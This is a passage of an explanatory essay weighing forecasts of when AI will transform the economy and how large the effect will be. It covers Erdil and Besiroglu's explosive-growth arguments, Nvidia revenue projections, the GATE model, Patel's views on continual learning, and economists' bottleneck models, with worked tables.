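The comparison also leaves out how well AI uses its computing power. A small number of AI systems that thought much faster and better than any person might speed up research more than millions of average workers. Besiroglu replies that a shortage of good reasoning isn't the main thing holding back the world economy. New technology also needs better supply chains, related inventions in other industries, and customers.

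Erdil finds some evidence that AI chips are not yet unusually productive. In early 2025, the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100, then a standard Nvidia chip, or its equivalent, which is close to world output per person. Revenue per chip had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had become much more capable, so nearly all of the growth in revenue had come from using more chips.

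### Nvidia's revenue since the forecast

Nvidia's growth has since sped up. In the quarter to July 2026 its revenue was 96.2 billion dollars, up 106 percent on a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). Its annualised revenue therefore rose by about 50 billion dollars a quarter over the year, compared with the 20 billion that Erdil described. At 20 billion a quarter, annual growth would have been only about 43 percent.

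The table projects Nvidia's revenue from each starting point to $20 trillion. The first three rows assume that the next doubling takes one year.

| Assumption about growth | Date, starting from early 2025 | Date, starting from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2032 | 2032 |
| Growth rate falls 15 percent with each doubling | 2037 | 2035 |
| Growth rate falls 30 percent with each doubling | 2051 | 2042 |
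| Revenue rises by a constant amount | about 2270 | about 2125 |

The date in the first row hasn't moved, because Nvidia kept growing as fast as that row assumes. The later dates have moved closer, because the slowdown they assume had not begun. By Erdil's method, the new data favour an earlier date. Faster revenue growth was also his main reason for shortening his forecast from 40 years to 30 in his conversation with Barnett.

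But one more year of doubling doesn't show that growth will continue until the 2030s. Internet revenue doubled about ten times before it slowed. Nvidia's sales also measure what companies spend on chips, not how much work the chips do. A company that buys chips in 2026 is betting on later revenue that may not come.

The threshold of 20 trillion dollars is also uncertain. If AI did remote work for a quarter of the wages people now earn, 5 trillion dollars would be enough. With no slowdown, the lower threshold brings the date only two years closer. With Erdil's 30 percent slowdown, it brings the date from 26 years after early 2025 to less than 12, because the last two doublings take more than half of the time. A late forecast therefore depends much more on the threshold than an early one does.

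### Building workers

The argument for a large effect is a version of Davidson's, in which AI makes it possible to increase labour through investment. Today, if an economy doubles its machines without adding workers, its output falls well short of doubling.

Erdil and Besiroglu express this with two numbers. The first, d, is the percentage by which output rises when everything that investment can build increases by 1 percent. The second, r, is the return to research, meaning the percentage by which technology in general improves when research effort increases by 1 percent. They take a value of 0.32 for r from a study of the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In their model, growth keeps accelerating if d + r is greater than 1.

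| | d | r | d + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment can build only machines and other capital | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Investment can also build workers | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

The value of 1 for d comes from the idea that an exact copy of the economy should produce as much as the original. If land or another fixed input matters, d is lower, but growth still accelerates as long as d is above 0.68.

Suppose an economy invests a fixed share of its output and takes five years to double its machines, AI workers and research effort. Doubling the machines and workers doubles output, and better technology adds another 25 percent, so output is 2.5 times as large. The economy now has 2.5 times as much to invest but needs only twice as much for the next doubling, so that doubling takes four years.

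| Doubling of machines, AI workers and research | Time it takes | Output at the end (start = 1) | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 years | 2.5 | 20% a year |
| Second | 4 years | 6.2 | 26% a year |
| Third | 3.2 years | 15.6 | 33% a year |
| Fourth | 2.6 years | 39 | 43% a year |

Without AI workers, doubling machines and research would raise output by only about 54 percent. Doubling them again would then take 30 percent longer than the first time, so growth would slow.

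This feedback is the first of Erdil and Besiroglu's three reasons for expecting explosive growth. The model also fits some of economic history, but they acknowledge that other theories, such as those that attribute growth mainly to laws and institutions, may be right instead.

Their second reason doesn't require any new technology. If AI workers are cheap enough, the economy can grow very quickly just by building more of them. Growth in this version of the model is roughly:

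g = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

Here s is the share of output that the economy invests, and c is the cost in dollars of building and running an AI that does the work of one person. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated c at about $15,000, from the price of chips and the same estimate of 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a brain. If the economy invests 20 percent of its output, g is 0.3, just enough for explosive growth.

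For the economy to double every year, as in Patel's subtitle for the interview, AI workers would have to be cheaper. At the same rate of investment, the formula gives a doubling every two years if an AI worker costs about $12,000, and every year if one costs about $4,600.

The estimate for the brain could easily be ten times too low. An AI worker would then cost $150,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would be unlikely at current prices. But they add that the price of computing power halves about every two and a half years, so the argument for explosive growth becomes stronger if AI takes another 10 to 20 years to arrive. The table applies this rate of decline to the pessimistic estimate.

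| Wait before AI can do all work | Cost of an AI worker on arrival | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 dollars | 11.5 years |
| 5 years | 37,500 dollars | 4.4 years |
| 10 years | 9,400 dollars | 1.7 years |
| 20 years | 590 dollars | 3 months |

The formula leaves out wear and tear, the cost of robots and the time it takes to build factories, so the last row is not a literal forecast. The table still shows how a later start could be more abrupt. As with a hardware overhang, though, waiting doesn't make the economy larger in the end.

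The third reason is that automation could raise output very quickly, even if it didn't permanently raise the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people still had to do a tenth of all tasks, output could rise about 100-fold under moderately strong bottlenecks. That would be growth of 58 percent a year if the rise took ten years, but only 12 percent if it took forty. They consider this the weakest of the three reasons, partly because the calculation assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI workers, whereas they estimated in their review that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers.

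### Nine objections and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated the chance that each of nine objections would prevent explosive growth, rating each one either "unlikely" (10 to 33 percent) or "very unlikely" (1 to 10 percent).

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere for decades |
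| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | Output could grow about a hundredfold first |
| Automation is too gradual | 10–33% | It would probably take 40 years at most, and the last tasks would add the most |
| AI doesn't reliably do what people want | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of the work, perhaps a quarter |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past estimates of output in rich countries show no consistent bias |
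| Research becomes too difficult | 1–10% | More AI workers could be enough without better technology |
| Customers prefer human workers | 1–10% | They would have to insist on people for a great many goods and services |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace human labour in general |
| Physics limits production | 1–10% | The economy is still very far from those limits |

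On regulation, they compare AI to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and tried to stop exports of machines. Smugglers got both workers and machines out of the country, and England eventually repealed the bans. The comparison is limited because English factories were free to use the machines at home, whereas a government that wanted to slow AI could restrict its use as well as its export.

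Whether shortages would prevent explosive growth depends on how quickly an economy can build. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and has briefly reached about 15. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help raise that peak to about 30 percent. Using a rule of thumb based on past growth, they estimated a 40 percent chance that some new shortage would appear before growth had risen tenfold. They lowered this estimate because the growing number of AI workers could produce a burst of explosive growth anyway.

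If the nine objections were independent, their odds would imply a 9 to 57 percent chance that none of them prevents explosive growth, or 24 percent using the midpoint of each objection's range. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is higher, at 33 to 66 percent, because they argue that the objections are likely to succeed or fail together. If AI is very good at solving problems, for example, it may find ways around several shortages at once. This is reasonable, but it makes the final estimate depend heavily on their judgement of how closely the objections are linked.

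In the introduction, they give even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. In the conclusion, they make the weaker claim that the odds of explosive growth are even if AGI arrives this century. They say Davidson's 2021 report tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

In the first version of the review, Erdil and Besiroglu said they may have searched harder for objections than for supporting arguments. They also said they had become more inclined to believe in explosive growth, which may have made their replies to some objections too brief.

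Since then they have also gained a commercial interest in the question. In 2025 Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett founded Mechanize, whose website, quoted by Fortune, puts the world's wages at around 60 trillion dollars a year. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu as saying that the company wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". Patel has disclosed that he is an investor. The belief that automation will be enormously valuable helps such a company raise money, but the belief that it will take decades probably doesn't, so their commercial interest is a better reason to be cautious about their estimates of how large the effects will be than of when they will come. But the review came out two years before the company existed, and readers can check the review's calculations.

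### Broad automation as the common cause

Some forecasters expect both a late date and a large effect because they think AI will speed up growth mainly by automating work across the whole economy. Erdil sees only about a 10 percent chance of anything like a software intelligence explosion within ten years, meaning that algorithms improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He thinks a researcher's job is nearly as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that better AI also needs more chips and data.

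If so, AI can't greatly accelerate its own progress until it is already doing much of the world's work. Today, faster growth in AI revenue adds little to the economy's total resources. Once AI can do most jobs, the whole economy can grow faster and build the power stations, chip factories and data centres that further progress needs. Erdil therefore sees no contradiction in expecting AI progress to slow in the coming years and economic growth to explode later.

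The economist Robin Hanson found a similar pattern in a 2001 model that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. In the model, intelligent machines are expensive at first and do only the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest. As they become cheaper, they take over most jobs. Growth stays at a familiar 4.3 percent a year until machines are in wide use, then rises to around 40 percent, close to the rate of improvement in computers at the time.

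In this account, the change comes late and is large for the same reason: AI has to be able to do almost everything before growth can feed on itself. One discovery could therefore undermine both halves of the forecast. If AI could transform the economy by automating research alone, the change could come much sooner. If some essential work proved impossible to automate, the change might still come late but be much smaller.

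### The GATE model

Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked before founding Mechanize, has built a more detailed model of this process, called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model). According to Epoch AI, Erdil initiated the project. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the process into three steps: investment pays for chips and better algorithms, these allow AI to do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

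Epoch AI's launch post *GATE* (2025) reports that the world could afford enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades, even under conservative assumptions about research. In its model, growth during automation runs at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year. The model assumes that enough computing power and innovation will eventually automate any task, so we can't use it to judge whether full automation is possible. It also assumes that AI can replace people in physical work without robots.

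Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how little automation the model needs to produce fast growth. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then tried more cautious assumptions: AI companies captured less of the benefit of their own research, investors were unsure how much work AI could automate, and workers who lost their jobs to AI couldn't move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

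But the model's near-term results are hard to believe. The default settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The same settings also imply that the world should have invested 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. The figure is so high partly because the model has a single planner make all the investment decisions, and by default this planner knows exactly what AI will be able to do. When Potlogea and Ho made investors less certain and let them capture less of the benefit, the share fell only to about 15 percent of world output. They don't fully understand why the model's figure is still so far above actual investment. Epoch AI recommends using GATE to study how the parts of the process interact, rather than for precise forecasts.

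Erdil's own forecast is much slower. In the spring of 2025 he told Barnett that growth above 5 percent a year was about 35 years away, whereas GATE's default settings produce growth of more than 20 percent in 2027. The model also complicates his argument, because if growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, the economy would start to accelerate long before AI could do all remote work. The extra output could then pay for more chips and bring full automation closer. GATE therefore gives more support to Erdil's view that the effect will be large than to his view that it will be late.

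## Does AI's weakness at learning on the job make it late and then large?

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu, made a similar forecast in 2025 for a different reason. He thought companies would still need people until AI systems could get better at a job by doing it. After that, he expected an enormous effect, because every copy of an AI could share what the others had learned. In November 2026 he stopped expecting a long wait, but he still expects the effect to be enormous.

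### What the models can't learn

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes spending over a hundred hours on AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated their work five out of ten, which impressed him, but they never got better. His human editors improved by noticing small mistakes and learning what the audience liked, whereas with an AI he could only rewrite the instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes.

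Improving through experience in this way is called continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why it is hard for AI. A language model stores its knowledge in numbers called weights, which developers set during training and then leave fixed. If they train the model on something new, those weights change and older knowledge can disappear, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The human brain avoids this partly by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly.

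Models also need far more data than people do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (pieces of words) by adulthood, whereas a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as many.

AI companies get around the problem by training models in advance on many skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel took this as a sign that AGI was not close, arguing that companies wouldn't need to teach these skills beforehand if models would soon learn on the job. But a company might teach a model Excel because banks will pay for it now. A reader made a similar point in the Dwarkesh Podcast comments.

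Patel also describes a dinner with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, which is that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each laboratory's slides or for each new small task.

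In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. He thought less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped. He also saw a good chance of a much longer wait, because he thought the computing power used for training could not keep growing at its recent pace past 2030. If AI still couldn't learn on the job by then, he thought the world might stay fairly normal into the 2040s.

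### Skilled immigrants and slow adoption

Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors, and some people expect companies to be similarly slow with AI. Patel calls this "cope", an excuse for what the models can't do. He borrows an argument from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, experienced immigrants can join an economy immediately. AGI could do whatever they do, so it could join immediately too.

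Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring a stranger is risky, but a company could copy an AI that had already done the job well. He concludes that if firms aren't replacing their staff with AI, the AI must lack something important.

The argument is more convincing about AGI than about today's AI. Few people who expect AGI soon think it already exists, so slow adoption of today's AI doesn't contradict them. An AI can also be very good at a job but too unreliable to do it alone. And some of the delay may come from missing tools. The same reader points out that Claude models became much more useful to programmers once Anthropic built Claude Code, a program that lets them work directly on software. Without it, people might have concluded that the models were no good at programming.

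Even skilled immigrants can't always start work at once. A foreign doctor usually needs a local licence before treating patients, and laws could delay a fully capable AI in the same way. But where no such rules apply, Byrnes's argument implies a short lag between AGI and its economic effects, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long one.

### Testing Patel's revenue figures

Patel's main evidence that AI lacks something important is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he wrote that this was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, more than AI companies' revenue. That overstates the gap. TBPN Digest (2025) put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $10 billion in July 2025. Ten thousand times that is $100 trillion, roughly the output of the whole world. The $20 trillion that Erdil estimated for remote work is about 2,000 times OpenAI's revenue.

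It has narrowed quickly since then, if press reports are right.

| Company | Date | Reported annualised revenue | How many times larger $20 trillion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2025 | about $10 billion | 2,000 |
| Anthropic | end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | about 300 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | about 290 |

Both 2026 figures are weakly sourced. Reuters attributed Anthropic's to one unnamed source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), and Axios attributed OpenAI's to unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Less than seven weeks before the Axios report, another report had put OpenAI's revenue at just over $40 billion. So large a rise in that time is a reason to doubt at least one of the two OpenAI figures. Annualised figures are also extrapolated from a shorter period,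 so they don't show money the companies have already earned.

Patel predicted that AI models would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. Even with the lower figure for OpenAI, the two companies together were already above $100 billion in the summer of 2026. His prediction would come true if that figure doubled once in the next four years, so it now looks too low.

Revenue grew severalfold while, by Patel's own account, the models still couldn't learn on the job. This weakens his argument that AI must do so before it can be worth much. But the two companies together earn less than 1 percent of $20 trillion, and the totals don't show how much comes from programming, where he already accepted that AI was useful.

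Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is allowing for the possibility that revenue will arrive late. According to Fortune (2026), he told Patel in February that Anthropic spends more cautiously than its rivals because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

### Copies that share what they learn

Patel expects continual learning to have a large effect because AI can be copied. If 1,000 copies of an AI each work for a day and combine what they learn, the AI gains about four working years of experience. With copies in every occupation, a single AI would in effect learn every job. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could produce superintelligence without better algorithms. Unlike a software intelligence explosion, it would depend on companies using AI widely.

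Much of what the copies learn would overlap. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand much less. If each tenfold increase in copies only doubled what they learned, a million copies would learn eight times as much as a thousand.

He also expects continual learning to arrive gradually. In June 2025 he predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI once continual learning was solved, but he expected companies to release a poor version first. In December he said human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and that rivals would quickly copy each advance. He guessed that by 2030 there would be significant progress on continual learning, but AGI would still need something else. If so, the change might be gradual but eventually large.

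Patel gives another reason to expect a late surge. People vary enormously in how much they contribute to white-collar work, and he thinks much of the value comes from the best of them. Observers who compare AI with the median worker will therefore overestimate it at first, then underestimate it later because its value will jump when it matches the best people.

In a made-up company, 90 ordinary employees each produce one unit of value a year and ten stars each produce 20, for a total of 290. An AI that matches the ordinary employees can replace nine-tenths of the staff but produces only 31 percent of the value. Once it also matches the stars, it can produce the other 69 percent.

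| AI can match | Share of staff | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employees | 90% | 31% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% |

Patel's main evidence for this is the huge sums Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pays top AI researchers. But these researchers are expensive partly because they are rare. If anyone could run a thousand copies of a top researcher, each copy would probably be worth much less than the original, though their total value could still be very large.

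A late breakthrough in learning could also take advantage of computing power that already exists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the June essay, estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime. He expected AI companies to use 10²⁷ in a single training run before long, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If someone discovered how to make AI learn as much as a person does from the same amount of computation, AI far more capable than people could follow almost immediately.

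### Notes instead of new weights

AI may be able to learn a job without changing its weights, by using what is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Many employees take six months to become useful, so a model that could hold a record of six months' work might become just as useful. Amodei expects learning within the context window to fall between human short-term and long-term memory, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

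In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Patel could get much better results from existing models. Patel had noticed that a model wrote better paragraphs after he rewrote one of its bad ones, but lost this understanding when the session ended. Mowshowitz suggests giving it a collection of such examples at the start of each session. Patel had also complained that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement to a program because its summary of earlier work left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz thinks the AI could write the reason in a comment next to the code, as a human programmer would.

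Patel replied to the general idea in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast). He argues that an AI can't keep adding to its context forever, and that people don't learn that way, because the brain compresses what it learns. Lessons that stay in the context also don't improve the underlying model. He estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to serve customers, and he considers it a waste that the models learn nothing from that work.

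He adds that some skills are hard to practise in advance. Thousands of copies of an AI can attempt the same programming problem and check their answers, but they can't all run the same election campaign. A campaign takes months to produce a result, and nobody can replay it to find out which decision mattered. An AI would have to learn from very few attempts, which is where current models are weakest.

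The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Patel on this point. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" that year. But Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) reports that continual learning still consists of saving text files and adding them to the model's context, often clumsily. For instance, Claude's memory might connect a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

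Some researchers are trying to change how models learn instead. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build AI that learns continually. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes Sutton as saying that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and curing forgetting wouldn't necessarily let AI learn from as few examples as people do.

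One of Patel's readers suggested testing whether models trained on more kinds of tasks learn unfamiliar tasks faster after release, without further training. If they do, and the effect keeps growing, advance training may eventually produce an AI that can learn on the job.

### Could AI discover the missing ability?

In June 2025, Kokotajlo accepted most of Patel's argument but expected an earlier date. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected AI to take over programming first and then the rest of AI research. He thought this would speed up research so much that an invention otherwise due in 2032 might come in 2028.

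A reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives numbers for the same argument. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, then after a few years of normal progress, 5 to 15 years of work would remain. Automated research might do that work in one to three years, which would require research to run five times as fast.

The reply adds that a company's AI systems might learn well together even if each one learns badly. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to master a job. If 10,000 copies gather that experience at once, they will master the job in a tenth of the time a person takes. But this works only for jobs that many copies can practise, and the reply gives winning a war as an example of one they can't.

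In December 2025, Patel thought it very implausible that AI could automate the search for a better way to learn. People had failed to find the algorithm for AGI in most of a century, and he doubted that an AI without a child's ability to learn would succeed.

By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He was impressed by METR's report on Anthropic and by AI's progress in mathematics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes him as saying that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics,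 in 88 hours.

He still thinks AI is bad at learning on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But he no longer expects this weakness to delay AI for long. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because researchers can measure whether a new method works. They could even measure learning itself by testing how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. An AI that is good only at research could therefore find ways to make later models good at everything else.

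Patel imagines as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so research would have to go about six times as fast. METR estimated only a doubling for Anthropic. Patel's December 2025 estimate put human-level continual learning about four to nine years away as of late 2026. If research went twice as fast from then on, and the speed-up applied to this problem, human-level continual learning would arrive between late 2028 and the spring of 2031.

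Some researchers doubt that AI's weakness at learning on the job will make its impact late and then large. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks AI will soon be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large experiments. He expects this to make research much easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. If learning on the job requires a very different kind of model, faster engineering may not be enough to produce one.

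Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) points out that AI can make its own training data in mathematics, by writing millions of problems and checking the answers, but can't do that for most jobs. Patel partly answers this with a study he paid for, which compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better or generated it with AI. An automated researcher could do both. But the study covers only the first stage of training, on large collections of text. For specific jobs, Patel's essay on data describes companies hiring hundreds of human experts to teach a model each skill.

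In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep progress accelerating. He published this in September, before METR's report. Even if he is right, Kokotajlo's argument about continual learning could still hold, because it requires only a few years of research running several times faster.

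Erdil debated Kokotajlo on the podcast later that November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 percent chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, and Erdil gives about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040, which is earlier than the dates he gave in 2025 but ten years later than Patel expects superintelligence.

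## Why might even very capable AI have modest effects?

Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about when AI will be able to do nearly all work, but they all expect an enormous effect once it can. Many economists are less sure. An economy needs many kinds of work at once, so the tasks that AI can't do could limit output no matter how cheap the others become. Economists call these tasks bottlenecks or weak links.

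### The arithmetic of bottleneck tasks

A production function is a formula that gives total output from the amount of each task done. The crucial number in it is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and the price of one task falls 10 percent relative to the others, firms use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the others. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and even an unlimited supply of one can't replace another.

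For tasks of equal importance, the standard formula is:

Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is total output and yᵢ is the amount of task i. If σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1, and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/yᵢ)

Suppose people do every task and complete one unit of each, so that Y is 1. AI then makes half of the tasks free.

1. Everyone can now have as much of the free tasks as they like, so 1/y falls to zero for that half. It is still 1 for the other half. The average is one half, so output doubles.
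2. The workers who used to do the free tasks retrain and move to the other half. With twice as many people on each remaining task, y is 2 and 1/y is one half. The average over all tasks is a quarter, so output is four times its original level.

If people still have to do a share h of all tasks, output can rise to 1/h times its original level when workers stay where they are, and to 1/h² times that level when they move.

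| Share of tasks people still have to do | Output if workers stay (start = 1) | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| None | no limit | no limit |

These are ceilings on the level of output, so approaching one speeds up growth only for a while. If AI took over half of all tasks in twenty years and then got no further, growth would temporarily be about 7 percent a year.

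The ceiling rises fastest when few tasks are left to humans, because each halving of the human share quadruples it. Two people who agree about everything AI has done so far can therefore disagree about the ceiling by a factor of 2,500 if one thinks AI will stop at half of all tasks and the other thinks it will reach 99 percent.

The ceiling also depends heavily on σ, whose value is uncertain. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates lie on both sides of 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume a value below 0.5. If half of all tasks became free and workers moved to the other half, output would rise 2.5-fold with σ at 0.25, fourfold at 0.5 and 16-fold at 0.75. At 1 or above, there would be no ceiling.

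### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's low estimate, about 1.25 percent more output after ten years, relies on Hulten's theorem and has little to do with bottlenecks. Under this theorem, when some tasks become slightly cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the saving on those tasks multiplied by their share of the economy.

Acemoglu estimated that within ten years firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for about 4.6 percent of tasks, and would save about 14 percent of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a rise in total factor productivity of less than 1 percent over the decade. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.1 for Acemoglu.

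The method gives a small answer only if AI does few tasks or saves little on each. Acemoglu published his estimate in 2024, before AI agents could do hours of programming by themselves. The estimate is better read as a forecast of how much firms will use AI in ten years than as a limit on what AI could do.

### Jones on weak links

The economist Charles Jones expects AI to improve very quickly but its economic benefits to arrive slowly. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

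Jones and Christopher Tonetti looked for the same pattern in American data since 1950. In their model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the industries they studied. At that rate, a machine that costs as much as a worker today would be about 45 percent cheaper for the same work in twenty years.

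Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its later TFP growth, even with machines improving as fast as they did. When the set of automated tasks is fixed, the tasks that people still do soon limit the gains from better machines. The weakest part of this history is the list of which tasks firms automated and when, because they got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a measurement they call "heroic".

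They then ran the model forward, letting automation speed up research and research speed up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even then, growth builds slowly and explodes only after machines take over the last weak links.

The results are preliminary and seem to have changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted much lower figures less than three weeks before the draft with the 2060 date, with output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), objects that even the fastest case has growth of only 13 percent in 2040. He expects at least 30 percent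 by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Jones's essay as a reason to expect little extra growth in the medium term. But Jones also thinks AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and could well raise the growth rate. In his account, weak links delay the large gains but don't rule them out, so he is closer to predicting a later but larger singularity than to predicting that AI's effects will stay small.

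Jones also expects that weak links could let AI do serious harm well before it raises growth much. When every link is essential, breaking one can do great damage. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* with Korinek and three other economists. The paper, published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by 2030. It assigns no probabilities to its scenarios.

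Their model divides jobs into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all the others, such as construction and cleaning. AI directly affects only the cognitive ones. The gain in TFP is roughly the product of four numbers:

1. labour's share of income, which is 60 percent
2. the share of human tasks that AI can affect
3. the share of that work for which people actually use AI
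4. the productivity gain each time they use it, as a natural logarithm

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. Output rises by more than that, because AI makes investment more profitable and firms build more equipment and data centres.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
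| Productivity gain when AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in output | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment in cognitive occupations | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The gains in TFP and output are relative to an economy without AI that grows by 2 percent a year. The modest scenario's gain in output is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate but arrives sooner.

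Each assumption in the extreme scenario is only about 2.5 to 3 times as high as in the modest scenario, but multiplying the assumptions together makes the gain in TFP almost 20 times as large. Two economists could therefore disagree only moderately about each assumption and still give very different forecasts. Even the extreme scenario falls well short of explosive growth.

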